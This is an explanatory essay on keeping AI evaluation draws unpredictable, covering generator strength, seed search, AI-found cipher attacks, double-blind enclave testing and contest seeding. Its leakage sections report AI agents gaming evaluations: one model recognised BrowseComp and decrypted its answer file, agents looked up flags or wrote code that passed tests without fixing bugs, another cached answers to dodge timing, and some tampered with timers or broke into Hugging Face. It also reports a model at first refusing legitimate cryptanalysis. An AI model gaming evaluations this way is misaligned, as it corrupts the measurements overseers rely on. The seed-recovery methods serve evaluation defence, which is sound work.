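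Nobody has proved that any generator is unpredictable in this sense. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. Cryptographers trust the leading designs because many capable people have tried to break them and failed. That is good evidence, but new attacks, including ones found by AI, could overturn it.

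### Networks trained on a generator's output

An AI could attack a generator by learning it from examples. Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue sequences from linear congruential generators. They never gave the network the formula. In each test, the network was given a run of numbers from a generator whose multiplier and increment were not in the training data, and had to predict the next number.

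The task was easy when all the sequences shared one modulus. For *m* = 2,048, a network with one layer and one attention head (the part that looks back at earlier numbers) was enough. For larger moduli, Tao and colleagues wrote each number as several digits in base 256 and trained a separate two-layer network for each power of two from 2¹⁶ to 2³². The network for 2³² reached 100% accuracy after about 22 hours of training on four A100 graphics processors. Given the same number of examples, it did worse with multipliers that specialists had picked for their statistical quality than with arbitrary ones.

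The researchers examined the small network and found that it relied on the weak last digits. To predict a number, it copied the lowest *k* binary digits from the number 2ᵏ places earlier, where 2ᵏ was the largest power of two that the sequence allowed. These digits are always the same at that distance. In the 16-item example, the first item is 7, or 0111 in binary, and the item eight places later is 15, or 1111, so their last three digits agree. The network then used several earlier numbers to work out the higher digits. Its accuracy rose in steps, jumping each time the sequence became long enough for the network to look back twice as far.

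Predicting sequences with an unfamiliar modulus was much harder. The network needed at least three layers, and training succeeded only within a narrow range of settings. In the largest experiment, Tao and colleagues trained a six-layer network for 85 hours on sequences with 32,768 different moduli, then tested it on unseen moduli up to 2¹⁶. They measured how many numbers the network needed before its predictions were right 60% of the time, far above chance but well below perfect accuracy. One attention head learned to estimate the modulus from the largest number so far.

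In both settings, the amount of output the network needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so increasing the modulus from 2¹⁶ to 2³² takes about 16 times as many numbers. The algebra above needs three numbers for either modulus. The network also saw complete numbers in their original order, which a draw from an item bank rarely provides.

Tao and colleagues postponed work on generators that hide part of their state, such as the PCG family. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, uses a PCG generator. In a follow-up later in 2025, Tao and Barkeshli trained networks that learned to predict small PCG generators, with moduli up to 2²², even from a single bit of each output. NumPy's version has a modulus of 2¹²⁸.

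The evidence is weaker for the Mersenne Twister. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a 17-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate steps can simulate the generator. The proof constructs suitable weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them. Li and Zeng also trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on Mersenne Twister numbers cut down to 8, 12 or 16 bits, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy. But they measured this accuracy on the training data, where a network can score well by memorising.

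In a separate prediction test on the 8-bit and 12-bit versions, the network was right 70% to 80% of the time. Guessing would be right once in 256 attempts on the 8-bit version. The network's accuracy is hard to reconcile with a proof by the inventors of the Mersenne Twister that, over its full cycle, any 623 outputs in a row take practically every combination of values equally often. If the 8-bit network received 256 numbers at a time, as in the training runs, it could not have predicted the next one from those numbers alone. It must have used something it had stored about that stream during training. Li and Zeng don't say whether the training and test numbers came from different seeds, so the result doesn't show that the network would predict a fresh draw.

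Li and Zeng also conclude that sequences made by their transformer resist prediction. Their evidence is mostly that the sequences passed 11 of 15 NIST statistical tests, but a linear congruential generator can also do well on such tests.

### A model that writes the attack

A general-purpose model can recognise the generator's algorithm, or try the few that common programming languages use, and write a program that solves for the state, so it doesn't have to learn the generator from its output. The program will be exact for any modulus. If a trained network failed to predict a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2⁶⁴, that would therefore be no reason to trust the generator.

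Models can already write attacks much harder than one on the Mersenne Twister, which is a programming exercise with published solutions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a practical attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack covers 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds and recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer.

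The tested system could also carry out such an attack during the test, especially if the seed generates the items instead of selecting them. Generated engineering problems, like those in Trashchenkov's benchmark, show the redrawn numbers in the question. If the evaluator used a weak generator or a short seed, an agent with the public program could work out the seed from one problem and generate the others. This would help the agent only if it had time to prepare for them, or if the seed also determined something the questions don't show, such as a randomised answer key.

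### Searching for the seed

None of this is necessary if the seed is short. Suppose the bank's order and the drawing program are public, each draw takes 1 item in 20, and the seed has 32 bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds. This length is realistic because people often seed a generator with a single number, and NumPy's older seeding function rejects a single number of more than 32 bits, though it also accepts a list of numbers. The developer has learned a few of the drawn items and wants the rest.

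The model runs the public program with every possible seed and keeps the seeds whose draws contain all the items it knows. A wrong seed produces an effectively unrelated draw, which has a 1 in 20 chance of containing any given item. Each known item therefore cuts the number of remaining wrong seeds by a factor of 20.

| Drawn items the developer knows | Wrong seeds left, 32-bit seed | Wrong seeds left, 256-bit seed |
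|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 billion | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 10.7 million | 2.9 × 10⁷⁴ |
| 4 | 27,000 | 7.2 × 10⁷¹ |
| 6 | 67 | 1.8 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 8 | 0.17 | 4.5 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁴ |

With eight known items, the developer can expect an average of 0.17 wrong seeds to match them as well as the right one. With ten known items, the developer can be practically certain of the seed and can use it to compute the other 490 items of a 500-item draw. If one draw takes 10 microseconds to compute, a single processor core can try all the seeds in 12 hours.

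The search can work even if the developer doesn't know the order of the items and is wrong about some of them. Suppose the developer has a list of 12 suspected items, and two of them are wrong. It can look for seeds that select at least ten of the 12, and on average only 0.025 wrong seeds will select that many. Knowing that an item is absent from the draw also helps, but far less, because 95% of wrong seeds leave it out too. The developer would need to know about 430 absent items to narrow 4.3 billion seeds to one.

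The same search works whichever generator is used. It can recover a 32-bit seed for ChaCha20 as well as for the Mersenne Twister, because it runs the program forwards and never has to reverse it.

About 60 known items would in principle be enough to identify a 256-bit seed, but trying every possible seed would take about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years at a trillion seeds per second. A large quantum computer could search faster using Grover's algorithm, but it would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps. For a 64-bit seed, a million cores that each tried 100,000 seeds per second would need almost six years.

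The difficulty of guessing a seed depends on its min-entropy, though, and a long seed can have very little. An evaluator who hashes the time of the draw with SHA-256 gets 256 bits that look random. If the developer knows the year, there are only 31.5 million seconds to try, or 25 bits, and seven known items will usually identify the right second. Even a clock that counts microseconds gives less than 32 bits if the developer knows the hour. Hashing a phrase such as the benchmark's name and version is worse, because a developer might guess it on the first attempt.

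A 32-bit seed is safe only while the developer knows none of the drawn items or can't use the seed it recovers. An old seed is useless to the developer if the evaluator draws new items with an independent seed after every test. But if the evaluator uses one seed for every round, the developer can work out all the later items from a handful in the first round.

### What AI has done to ciphers and hash functions

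With a cryptographic generator and a random 256-bit seed, the remaining worry is that somebody finds a flaw in the cipher or hash function itself. AI has made this worry more concrete. In July 2026 Anthropic published several attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, some on the same kinds of algorithm that generators use:

| Algorithm | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | Cipher | Attack on 7 of 10 rounds made 200 to 800 times faster |
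| LEA | Cipher | Practical attack on 13 of 24 rounds |
| Serpent-128 | Cipher | Practical attack on 6 of 32 rounds |
| Salsa20 | Cipher | Known attacks improved by less than a factor of 10 |
| SHA-1 | Hash function | Known attacks improved by less than a factor of 10 |
| HAWK-256 | Digital signature | Cost of finding the key cut from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ |

AES is the world's most widely used cipher of its type, and one of NIST's standard generators is built on it. The attack doesn't break the full cipher, and it is impractical even against seven rounds because it requires encrypting about 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of the attacker's choice under the same key. A developer studying a draw can't choose any inputs, and if the generator uses 32 bits per pick, 500 picks use only about 125 AES blocks.

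Salsa20 is the direct ancestor of ChaCha20, so an improved attack on it deserves attention, but a tenfold speedup is small relative to a 256-bit key. If someone could search for ChaCha20's key ten times faster than by trying every value, the key would be as strong as one with about 253 bits, and an 800-fold speedup would remove fewer than ten bits. SHA-1 is an old hash function with known weaknesses, and an evaluator setting up HMAC-DRBG today would use SHA-256.

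The trend is more worrying than these particular results. According to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. The AES and HAWK attacks each cost about $100,000 in computing and involved little human guidance, although Claude at first refused to work on AES, saying that nobody could improve the known attacks. Anthropic expects models to find flaws in less studied ciphers, which is a good reason to use a well-studied generator rather than a home-made or obscure one.

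The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that an attack that runs to completion is easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A small theoretical speed-up is much harder to confirm. An attack that actually predicted draws would be easy to check, because anyone could give it part of a generator's output and compare its prediction with the rest.

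### The undisclosed findings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence and code-making agency, announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged operators of sensitive government systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other US bodies also said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

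Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether the findings break the affected standards completely or only weaken some assumptions behind them.

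Some coverage confused this discovery with four papers on lattices that Anthropic had released on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. As Martin explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes how a quantum computer could attack two of those standards, and the other three support the security of lattice methods. The quantum attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to these papers.

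All public information about the undisclosed findings points to public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key or check a signature. It depends on an algebraic link between a public key and a private one, which a mathematical discovery can expose. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Valsorda examines which algorithms the NSA tells operators to look for. The list covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, and includes common elliptic curves of about 256 bits but not larger curves or RSA, an older public-key method. Valsorda infers that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. According to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic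 analysis* (2026), Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

ChaCha20, AES and HMAC-DRBG have no public key and don't rely on that kind of algebra. The official move to post-quantum cryptography also suggests that they are safe, because it replaces key exchange and signatures, which would not fix a broken cipher. The algorithms the NSA tells operators to adopt still include AES with 256-bit keys and the hash function SHA-384.

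The evidence is somewhat stronger for hash functions. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the new findings had seriously weakened SHA-256, the companies could hardly say that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. There is no equally direct argument for ChaCha20. The joint statement doesn't mention ciphers or hash functions, so their safety is an inference from what the companies and agencies recommend.

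Pseudorandom generators could remain secure even if public-key cryptography collapsed. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that now is an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is just choosing its new public-key methods. Green makes an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem, or where we live in "Minicrypt". Minicrypt is complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key cryptography is impossible. Theorists have proved that any of these one-way functions is enough to build an unpredictable generator. An evaluator in Minicrypt could therefore still expand a secret seed safely, even though online shopping between strangers would be hard to secure.

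An evaluator does have a special reason for caution, because the companies with the undisclosed findings are also among the developers whose models it tests. They may know of attacks that no outside cryptographer has seen. A simple precaution is to run two unrelated generators, such as ChaCha20 and HMAC-DRBG, from independent seeds and XOR their outputs. Predicting the result would then require breaking both. The draw also has to stay unpredictable only until the test is over, whereas a bank's customer records may have to stay secret for decades. A flaw found in 2030 can't help a developer prepare for a test in 2027, and the evaluator can switch to another generator for the next test.

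The December findings matter more for the systems around the generator. One generator that NIST used to recommend, Dual_EC_DRBG, was built on elliptic curves, but NIST withdrew it over fears of a backdoor. Beacons sign their values with public-key methods, and a forged signature could pass off a false value as genuine. An evaluator who sends a seed or an item list over an ordinary encrypted connection probably relies on public-key cryptography to set up the encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later, and anyone who decrypted that message could read the seed or list without predicting anything.

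## How can test items leak without anyone predicting the seed?

An evaluator could roll dice in an empty room, type the result into a configuration file as the seed, and then give an AI agent access to that file. The agent could read the seed without having to predict it, so better dice wouldn't prevent the leak. To prevent it, the evaluator has to control where the seed and the items go after the draw.

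### A password in public code

BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI encrypted the answers, but the public code for running the test contains the password. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had taken its answers to 11 of the problems from benchmark materials instead of doing the research. In two of those cases, the model had first identified the test.

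According to The Decoder, the model went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent out sub-agents to search for BrowseComp. It found the encryption method and the password in the public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face (a site where developers share models and datasets) and decrypted all 1,266 answers. A stronger cipher would have made no difference, because the model had the password.

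The leak had little effect on Opus 4.6's score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company found the 11 cases after improving its cheating detection. When it blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 such cases, and Anthropic found that it could solve only five of them without the leak. Both models could have gained more from the leak, because the decrypted file would have been enough for a score of 100%.

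Test items can leak when the seed is in public code. Programmers often write a fixed seed into a script so that others can repeat their results, then publish the script online. If the item bank is public too, as with the Ovambo translation benchmark and its seed of 42, a model with web access can run the script and find out which items are hidden. Deleting the seed later doesn't solve the problem, because version-control systems such as Git keep earlier versions of a file. An evaluator who has published a seed by mistake needs to draw the items again with a new seed.

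It's better for the public script to read the seed from a private file. Outsiders can still inspect the method, and the evaluator can release the seed after the test.

### Files the tested system can open

Keeping a file private doesn't protect its contents if the file is on the machine where the agent works. Hamin and Edelman describe an example in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its own logs from tests including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file they could open. A seed in the same file would have been just as easy to find.

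CAISI used a language model to search the logs for cheating, and people then checked the cases it found:

| Test | Tasks | What the agents did | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 498 | Downloaded a newer version of the software, with the bug fixed | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Wrote code that passed the tests but didn't fix the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
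| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws) | 15 | Caused the required damage without using the flaw | Several models |

Only the first two rows are leaks. In the other two, the agents gamed the marking, which hiding the items doesn't prevent. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench even included private tasks. One agent was supposed to crash a server with a specially written request but instead sent it random data until the server stopped responding.

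CAISI concludes that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common. All 14 models in its Cybench data tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. The search may have missed some cases. The leak may have mattered more on other benchmarks. As background, CAISI mentions that Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that the models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face.

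The CAISI models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still try to cheat. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR later documented.

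CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes some simple remedies. The agency says it now runs its coding tests fully offline and allows only software installation and approved websites in its hacking tests. It also recommends removing leaked solutions and version histories from the test machine and having language models review the logs. The models did better at this when given the intended solution, because they could then flag any success achieved another way.

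An evaluator can protect a draw by keeping the seed off the agent's computer. A separate computer makes the draw and marks the answers, and the agent's computer receives only the item the agent is working on. Because the evaluator knows the seed, it can also search the agent's computer for it before the test, especially the log files, where a script may print its seed by default.

### The same input twice in one run

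A secret seed can also fail because the evaluator reuses its output. GPU MODE, an online community for people who program graphics chips, holds contests to write the fastest program. One contest asked for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large batches of matrices, a standard but slow calculation. In July 2026, an entry from the user msuiche was in first place with a time of 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 milliseconds for the runner-up.

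In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, Twinkle, the entrant's AI agent that developed the program, explains the result. The contest's script generated the matrices once, ran each program on them without a timer to check the answers, then ran it again on the same matrices with the timer on. The winning program stored its answers during the check and returned them during the timed run. The answers were correct, so the program passed every test, but it calculated no eigenvalues while it was being timed. Twinkle's best legitimate version took 29.9 milliseconds. The entry has since disappeared from the ranking.

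This didn't require anyone to know a seed. Twinkle points out that secret seeds alone wouldn't have helped, because the program would still have seen each secret matrix several times, so it would have calculated the answer once and looked it up after that. The proposed rule is that a program must not see a timed input before its timed run, and the evaluator must not reuse that input afterwards.

The evaluator can compute a separate seed for each run from one secret seed using HMAC, the keyed hash from the previous section. The secret seed is the key, and the run number is the message. The resulting seeds are unpredictable, but the evaluator can reproduce them later. Starting a new process for every run also helps, because it clears whatever the program kept in memory, though not what it saved to disk.

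*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents try this. The benchmark, from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 235 problems in speeding up programs for graphics chips. Agents attempted all of them, and the researchers rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for cheating. In 67 submissions (1.6%), the program reused stored answers. Agents more often calculated with less precise numbers than the problem required (6.4%) or tampered with the timing functions (3.3%).

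The 1.6% covers only cases that the checks could catch. NVIDIA's script moves the input to a new memory address before every timed run, which defeats a program that identifies an input by its address. The GPU MODE program identified its input by the numbers in the matrix, which stay the same when the input is moved. Lin and colleagues rely mainly on a language model that reads the code before it runs to catch that kind of caching.

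The problem also occurs outside speed tests. Evaluators often give an agent the same item several times and average the results, because a single attempt is noisy. If the agent can keep notes or files between attempts, it may find its own earlier work, or even feedback on it. The evaluator therefore has to restore the machine to its original state before each new attempt.

### Asking a person or a chatbot to choose

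An evaluator might pick "random" items by hand or ask a chatbot for some instead of using a generator. A developer may then be able to guess which items were chosen, even though there is no seed to steal.

People are bad at choosing numbers at random. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites experiments in which 1,770 people named a number from 0 to 9, and 28.4% of them said 7. This gives the choice a min-entropy of 1.8 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a fair draw. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) discusses a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, in which those choosing between 1 and 100 favoured numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, and tended to avoid multiples of 10.

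Language models can be far worse. Ansari asked models for a random whole number between 1 and 30. Instead of collecting answers, Ansari calculated the probability of each number directly from the model, so the luck of sampling plays no part in the results. These are five of the most predictable models, in ordinary chat:

| Model | Favourite number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 17 | 99.7% |
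| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15 | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 17 | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 17 | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 12 | 80.7% |

A fair draw would give each number a 3.3% chance. Qwen3-8B's choice has a min-entropy of about 0.04 bits, so a developer who can run the same model can almost always guess it.

Most of this comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ansari compared 15 models before and after tuning, and all of them chose numbers less uniformly afterwards. The most uniform untuned model, OLMo-2-7B, gave its most likely number a probability of only 4.5%. The tuned models almost never chose the first or last number in the range, and they rarely chose multiples of 10, much as people do.

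*Deterministic or probabilistic?* found that models' picks were still clearly biased at very high temperatures, which make their output more varied. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, models had to choose between two options. Some said they were picking at random, but most of those still preferred a particular option. Their preferences hardly changed when the researchers explicitly told them to answer randomly.

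Ansari's figures suggest that a tested model could sometimes guess a related model's picks. If Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each pick a number from 1 to 30, they will both pick 17 about 90% of the time. But Google's two Gemma models would agree in roughly 1% of cases, because one nearly always picks 17 and the other 15. Models from different companies can also agree, as Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B do 97% of the time.

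In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied agreement between models more broadly. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that had no right answer and that earlier researchers had put to around 50 people. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If seven respondents out of ten choose A and three choose B, 48 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, which is 53%.

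When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than the people did, and models from the same family agreed more often than a mixed group. The models' lead shrank when both had to guess what somebody else would choose, and people did clearly better on one of the two question sets. Longer reasoning didn't help the models. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled.

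Neither study asked a model to guess which items another model would select from a long bank, so we don't know how well that would work. Ansari tested only single numbers up to 100, on fairly small models. The exact prompt also matters. Qwen3-1.7B's favourite number changed from 12 to 15 when Ansari started the reply with the word "Answer". A tested model wouldn't know the evaluator's prompt. The developer is a greater threat because it can try many likely prompts on the model that the evaluator used and prepare for the items that come up most often.

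The evaluator can avoid these problems by having the person or the model run a cryptographic generator. Ansari put one through the same analysis, and after 200,000 draws its total variation distance from a uniform distribution was 0.004, compared with 0.963 for Gemma 3 4B, out of a possible 0.967. If a model writes the program for the draw, the evaluator should check where the seed comes from, since the model may make one up. Among the tuned models, the most common favourite number between 1 and 100 was 42.

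### When the developer runs the model

An evaluator that keeps the seed and the item bank secret may still have to show the developer every item it uses, because most leading models run only on the developer's servers. The connection to those servers is encrypted, but the developer still receives the test in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. This is one way repeated tests use up a bank's hidden items.

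Evaluators usually handle this with contracts or an agreement that the developer will keep no logs. Even an honest developer might break such an agreement by accident, for example if a forgotten log ends up in the training data. The evaluator also cannot directly tell which model is answering. Trask and colleagues note that a computer's owner can in theory run a different program from the one the customer asked for and return false results.

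Open-weight models avoid these problems because the evaluator can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and test the model on its own machine. Developers of closed models rarely share their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### Google's double-blind evaluation

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners published a way to avoid this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes two pilot tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model, in which Google was not supposed to see the questions and the evaluators were not supposed to see the weights. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, used reserve prompts from AILuminate, the safety benchmark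 from the first section. No model had ever processed these prompts. In the second, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its working memory with a key that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor also contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign statements about the software it is running. In outline, a test takes five steps:

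1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but otherwise has no more control over it than the other party.
2. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also sends a fresh number that the signed report has to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
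3. Each party submits its code for the other to review. It can black out trade secrets, but a program then checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
4. Once both have approved the code, the weights and the prompts enter the enclave over encrypted connections, and the test runs.
5. The enclave releases the results to whichever party the two have agreed on, then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

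In the AVERI pilot, the parties divided the information like this:

| | Who had it | Hidden from |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | AVERI | Google |
| The model's answers | AVERI | Google |
| Model weights | Google | AVERI |
| Detailed grades | AVERI | Google and the public |

The last row has an exception. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, but it gave Google a confidential report that included some figures. Nobody published a safety score. Such a report is useful to the developer, but it is also feedback, and enough feedback can lead to overfitting.

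### What the evaluator still had to trust

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true only if several other things are.

The chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA in this case, have to keep their signing keys secret and build the chips correctly. Some of the lowest-level software in a processor is closed, so nobody outside the company can check it. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave still requires trust, but it is meant to ensure that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to cheat the user.

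In the pilot, though, the enclave ran on Google Cloud, so Google, the party that AVERI wanted to keep the prompts from, also owned the building and the computer. Google's services signed and verified the report on which software was running, which made AVERI more dependent on Google than the design requires. AVERI also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check that the hash matched, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open, and outsiders have validated the process for building it.

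The most serious gap was in the third step. Running Gemini with only open-source components was too much work for the pilot, so some of Google's code stayed closed, and AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. That code ran in the same enclave as the prompts, and Trask and colleagues themselves warn that untrusted closed code could copy a user's data out of an enclave. Nothing suggests that Google's code did so, and AVERI knew about the gap and accepted it. But for that part of the system, AVERI relied on Google's honesty, much as it would under an agreement to keep no logs.

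Enclaves also depend on public-key cryptography, both for the signed report and for the encrypted connections. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could therefore lead to a leak even if they don't affect the generator that made the draw. Someone who could forge the processor's signature could present an ordinary computer as an enclave and read everything the evaluator sent to it.

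Even with these gaps, the pilot protects items better than sending prompts to a developer in plain text. It makes accidental leaks much less likely, and a deliberate leak would have required Google to plant code to capture the prompts or attack its own enclave. If later versions close the gaps, an evaluator could reuse items many times without the developer learning them, so the item bank would stay usable far longer.

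The method is still a long way from routine use. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) tried out an earlier version with stand-ins for secret material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies these as GPT-2, a model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot used a real closed model, but one that fits on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many connected machines, and every connection would have to be encrypted too. Encryption slows the calculation by less than 5%, according to NVIDIA's measurements. Most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues hope to standardise.

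## When is a weak or public seed good enough?

Knowing the seed helps a developer only while the developer can still change the model, so an evaluator can freeze the tested system before picking the seed. If the frozen system can't use the seed either, the seed can be short, and the evaluator can publish it immediately.

The earlier bank of 10,000 items can illustrate how short the seed can be. Suppose the test has 500 items, the model solves 60% of items unprepared, and the developer can prepare 500 items. The developer has the bank and the drawing program and lacks only the seed. With a 10-bit seed, the developer can compute all 1,024 possible draws before the freeze and prepare the items that appear most often. An average item appears in 51 draws, and the 500 most frequent items appear in about 66 each. About 32 of the prepared items will then be on the test, compared with 25 if the developer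 chose blindly, which raises the expected score from 62.0% to 62.6%.

| Bits of the seed unknown at the freeze | Possible draws | Prepared items on the test | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 262 | 81% |
| 5 | 32 | 71 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 62.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 26 | 62.1% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 25 | 62.0% |

Ten or fifteen bits are enough here, as long as all of them are still unknown at the freeze. A 32-bit seed that exists before the freeze can be much worse, because a developer that learns ten of the drawn items can search for the seed, use it to identify the remaining items, and prepare for them.

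### A seed from the stock exchange

SMT-COMP is a yearly contest for SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true (for instance, whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of inequalities). Engineers use them to check software and chips for errors. The test items come from SMT-LIB, a public library of formulas, and most require only the answer "sat" or "unsat". Like AI evaluators, the organisers need a draw that rival developers will accept as fair.

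Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, set 10 June as the deadline for final versions of the solvers. The seed comes from two ingredients:

1. Each entrant submits a whole number along with its solver. The organisers add up these numbers, leaving out those from their own solvers, and take the remainder after division by 2³⁰.
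2. After the deadline, they take the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index, multiply it by 100, drop any remaining decimals and add the result.

The total seeds random(), a standard C function. It is a weak generator because, in the usual Linux version, each number is almost exactly the sum of the numbers 3 and 31 places earlier. But predicting its output gives no advantage once the solvers can no longer be changed. Winterer and colleagues give transparency as the reason for adding the index, since it guarantees that organisers "cannot manipulate the seed in favor of or against any particular submitted solver".

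The first ingredient is much older than the second. SMT-COMP's *Participants*, a web page from the 2007 contest, lists the numbers that entrants chose that year:

| Solver | Number |
|---|---|
| ArgoLib 3.5 | 63,432,546 |
| Fx7 | 42 |
| MathSAT 4.0 | 54,507,995 |
| Sateen | 21,223 |
| Spear 1.9 | 1,548,658,345 |
| Yices 1.0.10 | 7,952,367 |
| Z3 0.1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1,674,572,519 |
| **Remainder after division by 2³⁰ (the seed)** | 600,830,695 |

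Two more solvers came from organisers, so their numbers didn't count. Entries like 42 and 1 do no harm as long as at least one entrant picks its number uniformly at random and the others choose theirs without seeing it, because the remainder is then uniformly random.

An entrant that sees all the other numbers before choosing its own can produce any seed it likes. In 2026, entrants submit their solvers through public requests on GitHub, so the last entrant can see the others' numbers. It can also run its own solver on the public library, look up its rivals' past results and estimate its lead on every possible draw. The best of 2³⁰ draws would give it an estimated lead about six standard deviations above the average.

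### What the index adds

Suppose the index is near 22,000. Multiplied by 100, that is 2.2 million, which takes 22 bits to write down, but the leading digits are predictable. If people know the night before only that the index will open within 1% of its last close, there are 44,000 possible values, or about 15 bits. (The min-entropy is a little lower because small moves are more likely than large ones.) Traders can make a better forecast from overnight futures prices, and one accurate to within 0.2% would leave about 13 bits.

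That is enough to stop the last entrant. It can still choose its number, but the choice now determines only which run of 44,000 neighbouring seeds the result falls in. If neighbouring seeds give unrelated draws, good and bad luck almost cancel out within each run, and even the best run would be only about 0.02 standard deviations better than average.

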